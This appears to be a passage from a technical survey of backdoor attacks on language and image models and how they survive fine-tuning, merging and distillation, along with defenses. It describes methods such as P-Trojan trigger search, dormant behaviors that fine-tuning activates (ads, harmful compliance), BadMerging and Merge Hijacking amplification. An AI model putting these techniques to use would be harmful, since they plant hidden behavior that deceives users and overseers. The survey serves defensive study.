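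The naive plant mostly survived fine-tuning with BERT's standard settings. On movie reviews, its ASR was 100% in three of four tests. In the fourth, where the attacker had prepared with IMDb reviews, the ASR was 14.5% for the naive plant and 99.8% with the penalty. The methods differed more when the user chose a higher learning rate and smaller batches. The table gives the ASR for those settings, where a clean model's ASR was 6.3%.

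| Attacker's data | Naive | Naive, new vector | Penalty | Penalty, new vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user's own dataset | 39.5% | 50.7% | 50.5% | 63.1% |
| IMDb reviews | 10.3% | 29.0% | 29.6% | 52.8% |
| Yelp reviews | 25.5% | 37.6% | 14.3% | 50.0% |
| Amazon reviews | 14.7% | 57.2% | 10.3% | 55.8% |

The penalty alone did worse than the naive plant with Yelp and Amazon data, so avoiding conflict at the starting weights was not always enough. The penalty and the new vector together kept the attack success rate at 50% or more in every test. Spam detection was harder to attack even with the standard settings, probably because spam emails contain so many other signs of being spam. The best usable attack on it reached 57.8%.

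### P-Trojan: choosing a trigger that clean training reinforces

Cui, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, use the same inner product differently. Their attack, P-Trojan, changes the trigger. Before planting anything, the attacker searches for a string of tokens that makes learning the backdoor and learning a clean task call for similar changes to the model. The search maximizes the cosine similarity

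cos = (g_plant · g_clean) / ( |g_plant| |g_clean| )

where the gradients are those at the output of the model's last layer, which has far fewer numbers than the full set of weights. Ordinary SFT then plants the backdoor with the winning trigger.

Suppose a model had only two weights, and the clean gradient was (2, 1). Trigger A has the planted gradient (−1, 1) and trigger B has (1, 1), which is equally long. The inner products are

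A: (−1)(2) + (1)(1) = −1, with a cosine of about −0.32

B: (1)(2) + (1)(1) = 3, with a cosine of about 0.95

One clean step with η = 0.1 changes L_plant by −0.1 times the inner product. It raises the loss by 0.1 for trigger A and lowers it by 0.3 for trigger B. The user's training weakens the first backdoor and strengthens the second, although the user's data contain neither trigger.

In one comparison, P-Trojan's trigger had a gradient cosine of 0.60 and a 100% success rate after clean fine-tuning, while a trigger of arbitrary rare tokens had a cosine of 0.20 and a 70% success rate. Cui and colleagues take this as proof that alignment preserves the backdoor, but both cosines are positive, so by the simple formula both backdoors should have become stronger. The formula holds only for a small step from the weights where the gradients were measured, and the trigger search measures them before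 planting the backdoor changes the weights. Alignment seems to help, but the formula doesn't fully explain why.

The paper also derives an upper bound on the planted loss after fine-tuning:

L_plant(after) ≤ L_plant(before) + (β/2)Δ² − υΔG · cos

Here Δ limits how far the weights move, G limits the size of the gradients, and β and υ are constants. The term that helps the attacker grows in proportion to Δ, while the term that hurts the attacker grows with Δ², so even perfect alignment doesn't guarantee that the backdoor survives once the weights have moved far enough. The derivation also assumes that the user trains on the task the attacker aligned the trigger with, so survival under training on other tasks has to be tested experimentally.

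The team attacked two Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, and Llama 3.2 with 1 billion. They taught each model to refuse to classify a movie review when the trigger was present, using 2,000 poisoned examples that made up 40% of the data used to plant the backdoor. The first round of fine-tuning used clean movie reviews, as if the user suspected a backdoor in that task. The second used math word problems and short programming exercises. Both rounds updated all the weights.

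P-Trojan was compared with three other attacks. One used arbitrary rare tokens, one used a trigger optimized only to make the backdoor easy to learn, and the third, BadEdit, edited the weights directly.

| Model | Attack | ASR at release | After clean reviews | After math and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | rare tokens | 46% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen 1.5B | easily learned trigger | 100% | 4% | 17% |
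| Qwen 1.5B | BadEdit | 53% | 54% | 52% |
| Qwen 1.5B | P-Trojan | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama 1B | rare tokens | 87% | 4% | 2% |
| Llama 1B | easily learned trigger | 100% | 77% | 29% |
| Llama 1B | BadEdit | 49% | 53% | 55% |
| Llama 1B | P-Trojan | 100% | 100% | 100% |

In the smallest model, P-Trojan finished at 99% and the easily learned trigger at 15%. That trigger is the most informative comparison because it also started at 100% in every model. Its decline shows that a backdoor can work perfectly at release and still be mostly removed by fine-tuning.

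BadEdit's backdoor appears to persist almost unchanged, but its attack success rate is hard to interpret. Li and colleagues used BadEdit's original setup and did not report rates for a clean model. If the target behavior was one of the two sentiment labels, a success rate near 50% could be little better than chance. They also found that weight-editing attacks that worked on earlier models have much less effect on modern open models.

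P-Trojan survived several variations of the experiment on the 1.5-billion-parameter model. Its ASR was 98% when the user trained on math and code before reviews, and 100% when the attacker built it around math problems. In the main experiment, the finished model solved only 41% of the math problems, compared with 58.9% for a clean model after the same training, a difference that a user with both models would notice. Training on math and code first brought the math score back to about 58%, so the attack doesn't always reduce math performance this much.

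### Why protection against forgetting also protects the backdoor

Fine-tuning on a new task tends to erode old skills. To preserve them, users can mix some of the old data into the new, which is called replay, or freeze part of the model. In the second round, Cui and colleagues added 2,000 clean movie reviews to the math and code data for the two larger models, so the 100% figures in the last column above depend on replay. They ran the 1.5-billion-parameter model again without replay.

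| Second round of training | ASR | Reviews | Math | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All weights, no replay | 67% | 80.8% | 46% | 45.8% |
| All weights, with replay | 100% | 87.8% | 41% | 46.2% |
| Part of the model frozen | 100% | 95.0% | 58.2% | 9.8% |

Replaying movie reviews to refresh the old skill also refreshes the backdoor, because the attacker chose the trigger so that training on reviews would reinforce the planted behavior. The clean reviews failed to remove the backdoor in the first round for the same reason. Freezing preserves the backdoor more directly, by leaving unchanged some of the weights that encode it and the skill. It also seems to have blocked much of the new learning, given the very low code score.

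This harms users who try to preserve a skill, but it depends on the attacker guessing which skill that will be. Someone who replayed general conversations instead of movie reviews might not supply the gradient that helps the backdoor survive, though the team didn't test that. Even without replay, two thirds of triggered prompts produced the refusal.

### Backdoors that appear only after fine-tuning

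P-Trojan's backdoor is already active at release, so a user who happened to find the trigger could detect it before fine-tuning. *Poison-then-Hide* (2026), a paper on image models, points out that many backdoors built to resist fine-tuning leave the released model visibly compromised. The attack in *Finetuning-Activated Backdoors in LLMs* (Gloaguen, Vero and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem because the behavior stays inactive until the user's own fine-tuning switches it on.

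The attacker trains the released weights θ to minimize three losses at once:

λ₁ KL(θ, θ_clean) + λ₂ L_bad( FT(θ) ) + λ₃ L_bad( θ + ε )

The first loss keeps the released model's answers close to those of a clean model. For the second loss, the attacker fine-tunes a copy of the model for 50 steps on Alpaca, a general set of instructions and answers, and measures how far the copy is from the bad behavior. The attacker then adjusts the starting weights to bring the fine-tuned copy closer to that behavior. Tracing how each starting weight affects the result would take a lot of computation, so the method applies the gradient computed on the fine-tuned copy directly to the starting weights. The third loss rewards bad behavior after small random changes ε to the weights. One can picture the released model in a small region of good behavior, with bad behavior a short distance away in many directions.

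In most of the experiments, the model misbehaves on ordinary prompts once the user has fine-tuned it. Because the input contains no trigger, this isn't a backdoor by the usual definition. The conference version, *Watch Your Steps* (2026), calls it a dormant adversarial behavior and includes a variant that also requires a keyword in the prompt.

The team planted three behaviors: advertising a fast-food chain, complying with harmful requests, and refusing harmless ones. They then fine-tuned the released models for 2,000 steps on four ordinary datasets. As a control, the last column below shows how often a clean Llama model complied with harmful requests after the same training.

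| User's data | Ads, Phi-2 | Ads, Llama 1B | Harmful compliance, Llama 3B | Clean Llama 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (as released) | 0.3% | 0.3% | 3.1% | 4.4% |
| General instructions | 0.6% | 0.1% | 55.5% | 11.0% |
| Code | 47.2% | 11.3% | 89.9% | 42.7% |
| Math | 65.3% | 27.5% | 94.7% | 24.2% |
| Medical questions | 43.8% | 48.3% | 92.1% | 22.5% |

Fine-tuning on harmless data weakens safety training even in a clean model, so 42.7 of the 89.9 points after training on code would have occurred without the attack. The advertising results don't require this correction because clean models almost never mentioned the chain. Refusing harmless requests was the hardest behavior to activate, at no more than 25.2%, presumably because most fine-tuning data trains a model to answer.

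Safety tests before fine-tuning miss the behavior because the released model behaves well. Searching for triggers wouldn't help either, because only the keyword variant has one, and that keyword does nothing until fine-tuning activates it. The best outward clue is some loss of ability. The compromised 3-billion-parameter Llama solved 56.4% of a set of math problems, compared with 68.5% for the original, but someone who found it under a new name would have no original to compare it with. After fine-tuning, a user who tests the model only on medical questions may not see the advertisements. Gloaguen and colleagues recommend repeating the safety tests after fine-tuning. The behavior emerges within a few hundred steps, so a short trial run may be enough to expose it.

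The attacker doesn't need the user's data, and the attack was least effective when the data in the attacker's simulated fine-tuning matched the user's. An attacker who simulated fine-tuning on math got advertisements in 1.1% of answers after the user trained on math, but in 14.9% after the user trained on medical questions. This may be why fine-tuning on the general instructions used in the attacker's simulation failed to activate the advertising above. *Dormant Backdoor* describes another attack that works without knowledge of the user's task, and criticizes earlier attacks for assuming access to the user's data.

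Fine-tuning can also activate an attack designed for other changes that users make to a model, such as the one described in *All-in-One* (2026). Full fine-tuning of a compromised 8-billion-parameter Llama model on Wikipedia text activated a planted backdoor within 100 steps, with an ASR of 93%, and the backdoor was still active after 1,500 steps. When the fine-tuning data was programming exercises, the ASR never rose above 14% and gradually fell to zero.

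### How the user's choices affect survival

Gloaguen and colleagues repeated the advertising attack on the 1-billion-parameter Llama model five times with each of several fine-tuning settings. The first row is the setup from the main experiments.

| Change to the user's fine-tuning | Medical | Code | Math |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (all weights, 2,000 steps) | 43.6% | 12.7% | 26.1% |
| 10,000 steps | 31.1% | 10.9% | 8.2% |
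| LoRA | 8.8% | 0.2% | 3.6% |
| Twice the learning rate | 0.6% | 2.3% | 0.2% |
| One fifth of the learning rate | 4.8% | 0.3% | 4.0% |
| Gradual increase in learning rate at the start | 18.8% | 1.0% | 13.7% |
| Plain gradient descent instead of AdamW | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.4% |

The table suggests that the attack works well near one setup and poorly elsewhere, although the team calls it strongly robust to these choices. That could still be enough for an attacker whose model thousands of people download. The attack also worked to some extent with methods that the attacker had not simulated, such as DPO, after which 12.0% of answers contained advertisements.

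LoRA probably has opposite effects on the two kinds of attack. An ordinary backdoor is more likely to survive LoRA training because the original weights stay in the model. A dormant behavior needs the weights to move in a suitable direction, which a small low-rank addition may not achieve. The LoRA runs may also have trained too little if they used the same learning rate as full fine-tuning, which would be low for LoRA. Cui and colleagues didn't test LoRA, so nobody has shown how much it would help P-Trojan.

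Ordinary backdoors and dormant behaviors both work less well after fine-tuning at a high learning rate. In the BERT experiments, raising the rate from 0.00002 to 0.00005 cut the attack success rate from 100% to 65%, while smaller batches alone made almost no difference. Kurita and colleagues suggest fine-tuning at a rate just below the point where training breaks down. This reduces accuracy somewhat, and the attack still worked on more than half of the reviews. Unlike ordinary backdoors, dormant behaviors also work poorly at a low rate.

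Longer training weakened the dormant behavior only moderately in two of the three datasets. P-Trojan was tested against only three passes over at most 5,000 examples of each task. Training on 100,000 harmless examples nearly eliminated the fine-tuning backdoor of Souly and colleagues, so P-Trojan's near-perfect survival may not extend to a large fine-tuning run.

The content of the user's data can weaken a backdoor or help it survive. Examples that pair the trigger with normal answers train the model against an ordinary backdoor, which is why attackers prefer rare strings. Real names can also work as triggers. Kurita and colleagues got an attack success rate of 100% with the names of five technology companies. In the P-Trojan study, fine-tuning on data from the attacked task removed the rare-token backdoors from the two larger models but had no effect on P-Trojan itself.

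### Removing a backdoor on purpose

A user who suspects a backdoor but doesn't know the trigger can start with more clean fine-tuning. This works against carelessly planted backdoors but not against P-Trojan. It also activates dormant behavior, so a user who doesn't test the model afterwards could end up with a worse model than the one they downloaded.

A defender can also try to remove a backdoor by planting a second one. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* tests a procedure in which the defender trains the model to give a harmless response to a trigger the defender chooses, then makes it unlearn that response. In 115 experiments, the first step alone erased about 56% of the original backdoors, and the second removed almost all the rest. When a model contained up to four backdoors, the first step erased only about 36% of them. Unlearning one known backdoor then removed 52 of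 the 60 others, leaving eight that an attacker could still use.

The original backdoor never persisted when the defender's trigger was of the same type as the attacker's. A defender who doesn't know the attacker's trigger may choose the wrong type, so trying several would be a reasonable precaution.

*Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026) likewise found that unlearning one backdoor can suppress others, and *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) builds on the idea that different backdoors share internal mechanisms. If they do, damaging the mechanism through a known backdoor should disable an unknown one. Attackers who know of these defenses could try to evade them. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* acknowledges that someone could design a backdoor whose effect on the model's activations is far from that of the defender's examples.

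If the user knows the trigger or can reconstruct it, the obvious method is gradient ascent, which reverses ordinary training by raising the loss on the attacker's answer. Chapagain, Hamdi and Filali Boubrahimi (2026) explain in *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal* how this can fail in a text classifier. The classifier scores each class and converts the scores into probabilities. One step of gradient ascent lowers the target class's score in proportion to 1 minus its probability and raises every other class's score in proportion to that class's own probability.

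Suppose a trigger makes a classifier label a business story as sports with 90% probability, science with 7%, business with 2% and world news with 1%. A step of size 1 changes those labels' scores by −0.10, +0.07, +0.02 and +0.01, respectively. The score for science rises more than the score for business, the correct label, and after enough steps the trigger will make the classifier label business stories as science. The original ASR is then zero, although the trigger still controls the output. To catch this, a tester has to measure the classifier's accuracy on triggered inputs as well as the original ASR.

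Chapagain and colleagues instead train the classifier to give the same probabilities with and without the trigger. They report better accuracy on triggered inputs and less shifting than with earlier methods, with little loss of accuracy on clean inputs. But the method isn't guaranteed to work on triggers that the defender didn't include.

A defender can prune a model without knowing the backdoor's trigger. Pruning removes neurons that are mostly inactive on clean inputs, on the theory that the backdoor uses them. In the image models tested in *Benign on Label, Malicious by Design* (2026), the attack success rate stayed high until pruning had removed so many neurons that clean accuracy also dropped substantially. The attacker's training data in that paper include camouflage examples that keep the backdoor inactive until the developer makes the model unlearn them.

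No single removal method works against all of these attacks. Li and colleagues found that defenses designed for one stage of fine-tuning rarely work against attacks from another, and that the results depend on the model and its safety training. A user who can't remove the backdoor could try to block triggered inputs instead. When Cui and colleagues ran an existing detector on P-Trojan, it caught 99% of triggered prompts but also flagged 10% of clean ones. If 10 prompts in 10,000 contained the trigger, the detector would catch nearly all of them but also flag about 1,000 clean prompts.

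## Merging a backdoored model with clean ones

Unlike fine-tuning, merging changes weights by arithmetic alone. It multiplies each task vector by a coefficient λ and adds the result to the shared base θ₀, so a backdoored model with λ = 0.3 contributes only 30% of the weight change that planted the backdoor. Ordinary backdoors often disappear at that strength. But attackers who expect someone to merge their model can design backdoors to survive this scaling, and some of these still work on nearly every input that contains the trigger.

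### What a small coefficient does to a backdoor

Suppose four chatbots share a base, and one of them has the marigold backdoor. Let s be the merged model's preference for answering a marigold message in French, so that it answers in French whenever s is above zero. The base has s = −2. The backdoored task vector raises s by B at full strength, and the three clean ones have no effect on it. If s changes in proportion to the weights, then

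s = −2 + λB

| Strength of the backdoor (B) | Before merging (λ = 1) | Merged at λ = 0.3 | Merged at λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4 (French) | −0.2 (no French) | −1.4 (no French) |
| 12 | 10 (French) | 1.6 (French) | −0.8 (no French) |
| 30 | 28 (French) | 7 (French) | 1 (French) |

All three backdoors have an ASR of 100% before merging, so they can't be distinguished by testing at that stage. At λ = 0.3, the weakest one stops working and the other two still work every time. Real prompts have different thresholds, so the ASR over a whole test set falls more gradually.

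The coefficient depends on the merging method. Task arithmetic commonly uses 0.3 no matter how many models are merged, so adding a fifth clean chatbot would not dilute the backdoor further. Simple averaging gives each of n models a coefficient of 1/n, which is 0.1 for ten models.

The assumption of proportional change is only approximate. Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameters to Feature Space*, build on the finding that when two models share a base, the internal activations of their weighted average are close to the weighted average of their activations. They bound the error by

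α(1 − α) H ‖δ‖² / 2

where α is the mixing proportion, H limits the curvature of the network's output between the two models, and ‖δ‖ is the distance between their weights. Doubling the distance quadruples the bound, so the approximation may be poor for models that have moved a long way from their base.

Merging also dilutes a backdoor only if it is in a task vector. A backdoor from poisoned pretraining data would already be in θ₀, which enters the merge at full strength. Merging several models built on that base would not dilute it, although their fine-tuning might have weakened it. The merging experiments below all planted their backdoors after pretraining.

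### Merging as a cure

In *Here's a Free Lunch*, Arora, He and colleagues (2024) proposed removing backdoors by averaging a suspicious model with others. They fine-tuned BERT to classify movie reviews and poisoned 20% of the training examples so that the model would label positive reviews negative when a trigger was present. They did this with five kinds of trigger, then averaged each backdoored model with up to three clean models they had trained on reviews from IMDb, Yelp and Amazon.

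The table gives the attack success rates. For one and two clean models, it shows the average over the three possible choices.

| Trigger | Before merging | One clean model | Two | Three | A clean model alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare words | 100.0% | 87.4% | 40.6% | 13.1% | 8.6% |
| Inserted sentence | 100.0% | 65.4% | 15.7% | 5.1% | 3.8% |
| Unusual sentence structure | 95.7% | 70.2% | 39.7% | 30.1% | 16.8% |
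| Synonyms | 97.9% | 80.3% | 51.9% | 36.9% | 21.5% |
| Words associated with the target label | 81.5% | 58.0% | 47.3% | 42.9% | 41.4% |

Each added clean model weakened the backdoor, and accuracy on ordinary reviews fell by only about a point. The last column serves as a control, showing how often a clean model misreads the altered reviews. Merging with three clean models brought the inserted-sentence backdoor almost down to this level but left the synonym backdoor about 15 points above it. A merge of clean models would have been a better control, since merging itself might change how often the model misreads such reviews.

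The choice of clean model mattered too. The inserted-sentence backdoor had an ASR of 99.4% after averaging with the IMDb model but only 23.9% with the Amazon model, although λ was one half in both cases. Clean task vectors can therefore counteract a backdoor, an effect that is missing from the marigold example.

Training time may account for some of these differences. When Arora and colleagues averaged a backdoored model trained for nine passes over its data with a clean model trained for three, the attack success rate was 67.3%, much higher than for other combinations. Longer training usually moves the weights further from the base, which gives the backdoored model more influence on the average. An attacker could therefore make a backdoor more likely to survive merging by training for longer.

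Merging can weaken a backdoor even when the other models are backdoored too. Averaging five backdoored models, each with a different trigger, reduced the rare-word ASR to 17.3% and the inserted-sentence ASR to 4.0%. Each model was effectively clean with respect to the other four triggers. Averaging would help much less if one attacker had uploaded several models with the same trigger.

The method also worked on larger language models. Backdoored models from a public competition produced a malicious string on 98.5% of triggered prompts, and averaging them with a clean model reduced the rate to 2.0%. On a test of predicting the last word of a passage, the merged model scored 55.5%, which was worse than the clean model's 61.8% but better than the backdoored model's 50.0%.

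None of the attackers in these experiments had planned for merging. Even Kurita and colleagues designed their weight-poisoning attack only to survive fine-tuning, and averaging neutralized it too.

### BadMerging: a backdoor that works at any coefficient

*BadMerging* (Zhang, Chi and colleagues, 2024) introduced the first backdoor designed specifically for merging. (This team is not the one that poisoned OLMo's pretraining data.) They used CLIP, a model that converts an image and the name of each possible class into vectors, then chooses the class whose vector best matches the image. Developers usually fine-tune only the half that processes images, so the class names have the same vectors in every model.

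In one experiment, researchers merged six CLIP models, each fine-tuned for a different task, such as recognizing cars or traffic signs. One model contained a backdoor triggered by a small patch in the image. An ordinary backdoor of this kind worked on every triggered image before merging and on at most 5% afterwards.

To see why, the team varied the backdoored model's coefficient, λ. At λ = 1, the vectors of triggered images formed a tight cluster that the model assigned to the target class. As λ fell, they moved back toward positions determined by the images' real content. At λ = 0, the merged model contained nothing from the attacker, so the patch had no special effect.

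BadMerging prepares for both ends of this range. First, the attacker searches for a patch that makes the clean, public base model favor the target class. The patch then has some effect even at λ = 0. Next, the attacker fine-tunes a model to respond to that same patch, as in an ordinary backdoor. During this training, the attacker mixes the image vectors of the base and the backdoored model in random proportions:

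F = p · V_adv(x\*) + (1 − p) · V_base(x\*)

Here x\* is an image with the patch, V_adv and V_base are the two models' image encoders, and p is a random number between 0.1 and 1. The loss penalizes the model unless F matches the target class, so the backdoor has to work even when V_adv supplies only a small part of the mixture. In the marigold example, the first step would raise the base's score from −2 toward zero and the second would increase B.

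Zhang and colleagues say the mixing is necessary because the boundary of the target class is curved, so a point between two successful vectors can fall outside it. This can't be the whole explanation, because CLIP compares vectors by inner products, so if two vectors both match the target class best, any weighted average of them does too. The intermediate failures more likely come from images on which the patch alone doesn't fool the model, or from merged models whose vectors don't lie on the straight line between the two successful ones.

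The attacker can target the task of their own contributed model (on-task) or the task of someone else's (off-task). In the off-task test, the attacker supplied a model for recognizing everyday objects and tried to make the merged model label any car as an Acura RL. The attacker knew the name of this class and had five pictures of it, but knew nothing about the other classes. The attacker therefore used random class names in place of the missing ones and trained on slightly altered crops of the five pictures.

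The table shows the ASR when the attacker contributed the object-recognition model. "Patch alone" means the attacker used the optimized patch but planted nothing in the model.

| Merging method | Ordinary backdoor, on-task | Patch alone, on-task | BadMerging, on-task | Patch alone, off-task | BadMerging, off-task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task arithmetic | 5.0% | 18.2% | 98.1% | 48.4% | 96.3% |
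| TIES | 2.0% | 52.3% | 99.3% | 54.5% | 90.3% |
| RegMean | 1.2% | 42.2% | 96.7% | 57.5% | 89.2% |
| AdaMerging | 3.8% | 23.2% | 99.5% | 37.2% | 95.0% |
| Surgery | 1.3% | 11.5% | 99.2% | 29.4% | 90.8% |

TIES, RegMean, AdaMerging and Surgery all failed to protect the merged model. TIES discards small weight changes and resolves sign conflicts, RegMean is designed to match the original models' activations, AdaMerging learns a coefficient for each layer, and Surgery adds a small correction module.

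The patch-alone columns are the right controls for survival because they show the trigger's effect without the planted behavior. With TIES, the patch alone fooled the merged model on about half of the images, so planting the backdoor added 47 points on-task and 36 off-task. With task arithmetic, it added 80 and 48. The planted behavior clearly survived, but the headline rates overstate its contribution because they include the patch's own effect.

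The merged model's accuracy on ordinary images stayed within about 0.2 percentage points of that of a clean merge. Merging more tasks at the same coefficient weakened the attack only slightly. The on-task attack success rate fell from 100% with two tasks to 92.5% with eight.

### Treating the backdoor as a difference of weights

Pawlak, Dubiński and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Vectors*, apply task arithmetic to the backdoor itself. They fine-tune two models for the same task, one with the backdoor and one without, and subtract:

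b = θ_backdoored − θ_clean

Adding a backdoor's vector b to a clean model installs the backdoor, and adding a larger multiple of b makes it more effective with hardly any loss of accuracy on clean images. Subtracting b weakens the backdoor. Adding one backdoor's vector often also raises the success rate of another backdoor.

Merging works only if the models share a base. Fine-tuning moves each model fairly little from that base, so a given weight has roughly the same role in all of them and their differences from the base can be added. The models also share the base's weaknesses. An attacker with the base's public weights can search for a patch that fools it, and the same patch will tend to fool models built from it.

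Pawlak and colleagues call these inherent triggers, and found that they could still work when every model in the merge was clean. This is a danger to users, but it doesn't show that a planted behavior survived merging, because none had been planted. An arbitrary patch, such as a white square, had no effect unless the merge included a backdoored model.

BadMerging was less reliable when all the models were trained on the same task. Pawlak and colleagues merged one backdoored model with nine clean ones at λ = 0.1 and measured the following success rates on two image datasets.

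| Attack | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed patch | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| Fixed patch, combined vector | 12.2% | 29.5% |
| BadMerging | 27.3% | 84.0% |
| BadMerging, combined vector | 97.2% | 99.99% |

To make the combined vectors, the team subtracted several clean models from a backdoored one, added up the differences, and kept only the weights whose differences all had the same sign. They suggest this isolates the parts of the change that matter most to the backdoor. A version that kept the same number of weights at random reached only 35.9% with BadMerging on CIFAR-100, so it seems important which weights are kept.

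The size of the backdoor's weight change probably matters too. The published algorithm sums the differences instead of averaging them, so combining five can make that change about five times as large, which would offset much of the dilution at λ = 0.1. Comparing the combined vector with a single difference multiplied by five would separate the effect of size from the effect of combining differences.

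### Defenses at merge time

A defender can try subtraction without knowing the attacker's trigger. Pawlak and colleagues planted a white-square backdoor in their own model, calculated the backdoor's vector, and subtracted a multiple of it from the merged model. They hoped different backdoors would be similar enough for this to weaken the attacker's.

Subtracting half of the vector reduced BadMerging's success rate from 27.3% to 11.1% on CIFAR-100 and from 84.0% to 50.7% on ImageNet-100, and lowered accuracy by about 0.7 points. The method was much less effective against strong combined attacks. With four differences combined, the attack still succeeded on 99.1% of triggered ImageNet-100 images. The team describes the method as a simple baseline for further research.

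Zhu and colleagues argue that subtraction tends to damage useful skills because the same weights can serve both a skill and a backdoor. They instead train an additional "anti-backdoor" task vector and mix it in:

θ = θ₀ + (1 − α)τ_merged + ατ_anti

Since the defender doesn't know the trigger, the method learns disturbances to the model's activations that resemble the effects of a backdoor. It then trains the new task vector so that the model answers correctly despite them, for every value of α. Zhu and colleagues report strong protection for both full fine-tuning and LoRA. Some of this protection could come from dilution, because the factor 1 − α shrinks everything in the original merge. Mixing in an ordinary clean task vector at the same α would show how much the training adds.

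A third defense is to look for the weights that the backdoor uses and reset them to their base-model values. *Mitigating the Backdoor Effect for Multi-Task Model Merging via Safety-Aware Subspace* (Yang, Tang et al., 2024) learns two masks over the task vectors. One marks weights where the tasks interfere with each other, and the other marks those especially sensitive to an artificial disturbance of the images. The remaining weights form what the paper calls a safe subspace.

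The safe-subspace method was tested on merges of six CLIP models, two of which had backdoors made with TrojViT, an attack on vision transformers. With the most accurate ordinary merging method, the attack success rate (ASR) averaged 70.8% on the two attacked tasks. The safe-subspace method lowered it to 64.5%, but clean models averaged only 33.2% on the same triggered images, so much of the backdoor remained. On one task, classifying satellite images, the ASR was still 85.6%.

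Although TrojViT was not designed for merging, its attack success rate (ASR) on the satellite images was 100% after plain averaging, which gave each of the six models a coefficient of one sixth. A clean model for that task had an ASR of 24.4%. Ordinary backdoors therefore do not always disappear in a merge. However, the patch might also work on merged models that have no planted backdoor, as BadMerging's patch does. A merge of six clean models would have tested this.

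The same control is missing from a second finding. Yang and colleagues report that backdoors spread to the tasks of the clean models in the merge. For a model that reads house numbers, the attack success rate (ASR) rose from 36.2% to 73.2% after plain averaging. But accuracy on ordinary house numbers fell from 96.3% to 66.0%, so some of the increase in ASR may come from ordinary errors that happened to fall on the target class.

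### Merging language models and LoRA adapters

Many people fine-tune language models with LoRA, which restricts weight changes more than full fine-tuning does. According to *LoBAM* (2024), earlier attacks on merging became ineffective when the attacker used LoRA. In the paper's attack, the attacker trains one malicious and one clean version of the model, then amplifies the difference between them before releasing the result. If the attacker multiplies the backdoor's contribution by k and the user merges with coefficient λ, the contribution in the merged model is kλ times the original. With λ = 0.3, k = 3.5 would restore the backdoor to slightly more than its full strength.

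Amplification can also ruin the model the attacker releases. Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested several attacks on Llama 3 8B in *Merge Hijacking*, using LoRA throughout. They merged one backdoored model with two clean ones by task arithmetic. The backdoored model's task was to judge whether two sentences had the same meaning, and the trigger was supposed to make it output one fixed word instead.

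| Attack | ASR after merging | Accuracy of the released model | Accuracy after merging |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | n/a | 80.8% | 77.8% |
| Ordinary backdoor | 0% | 77.2% | 68.2% |
| LoBAM, k = 2 | 0.4% | 6.0% | 54.6% |
| LoBAM, k = 3.5 | 100% | 0.0% | 50.6% |
| Merge Hijacking | 100% | 80.8% | 74.4% |

The jump from 0.4% to 100% as k increases is what one would expect from a backdoor with a threshold. But anyone who tested the LoBAM models on ordinary sentences would have decided not to merge them.

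Merge Hijacking avoids this problem by amplifying the backdoor first and repairing the model afterwards. The attacker fine-tunes the base model on several unrelated tasks, once with poison and once without, and takes the difference between the two sets of weights as the backdoor vector. The attacker then drops some of the vector's entries at random, with the smallest most likely to be dropped, and enlarges the rest to compensate. The result is doubled and added to the base model. A final round of fine-tuning, still with some poisoned examples, teaches the model its advertised task. With three other merging methods, the ASR was between 92% and 97%.

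The attacker didn't know which clean models the user would add or which merging method the user would choose. Yuan and colleagues also report that the backdoor survived two defenses applied while the model runs, one of which paraphrases the user's input, and a third that prunes and retrains the model. Arora and colleagues did not test their averaging defense against an attack like this. Merging the backdoored model with two clean ones is close to that defense, and it left the backdoor fully effective in Yuan and colleagues' experiments.

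These results suggest that dilution and amplification work the same way in language models as in image models. The optimized patch is harder to transfer to language models because a pixel can change by tiny amounts while a text trigger has to consist of whole tokens, and because most language models don't choose from a fixed list of classes. In Yuan and colleagues' comparison, their adaptation of BadMerging had an ASR of 0% even before merging, so its failure afterwards isn't evidence about whether such a backdoor would survive merging. P-Trojan shows that attackers can optimize text triggers for fine-tuning by searching for tokens that clean training reinforces, but that experiment did not test merging.

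Tests on language models have also used simple target behaviors, such as producing one fixed word. A more complicated behavior might break down at a merging coefficient that leaves a simple one intact. The evidence for the subtraction and safe-subspace defenses comes only from image models, and Pawlak and colleagues say that no one has yet explored how useful their approach is for large language models.

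Checking each model before the merge may not be enough either. Pawlak and colleagues cite other research on attacks in which a sequence of merges assembles or activates the backdoor. In the marigold example, a component with B = 1.9 would be harmless alone, with s at −0.1. Merging two such components at λ = 0.3 would also be harmless, with s at −0.86, but merging four would raise s to 0.28 and make the chatbot answer in French. An attacker would need to get all four into the same merge, unless the user chose larger coefficients or the attacker amplified the parts so that the amplification cancels out in each model alone.

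## Distillation on ordinary prompts from a backdoored teacher

Unlike a merged model, a distilled student contains none of its backdoored teacher's weights. De Muri and colleagues found that existing backdoors mostly do not transfer to the student, as one might expect if the developer's prompts never include the trigger and so never elicit the target behavior. They also found that an attacker can make a backdoor transfer by building its trigger from common words.

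### Why rare triggers usually fail to transfer

The team first tested six known backdoors in Llama 2 teachers, all meant to make the model comply with harmful requests. They distilled each teacher into a clean 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, using the instructions in Alpaca and the teacher's next-token probabilities. An AI judge then scored the students' answers to 300 harmful requests.

| Trigger | Teacher ASR | Teacher FTR | Student ASR | Student FTR |
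|---|---|---|---|---|
| One rare word | 23.3% | 2.7% | 0.7% | 3.0% |
| Any one of several words | 10.3% | 5.0% | 4.3% | 4.3% |
| Several words together | 36.7% | 5.3% | 3.7% | 4.3% |
| A phrase giving the year | 21.0% | 4.7% | 5.7% | 3.7% |
| A topic | 19.3% | 3.3% | 5.0% | 2.0% |
| One word, planted through preference training | 93.3% | 12.7% | 2.0% | 1.3% |

Every student had an ASR below 6%, and adding the trigger never raised it by more than 3 percentage points. The trigger words appeared in at most about 1% of Alpaca's instructions, so the students had almost no chance to learn how the teacher responds to them.

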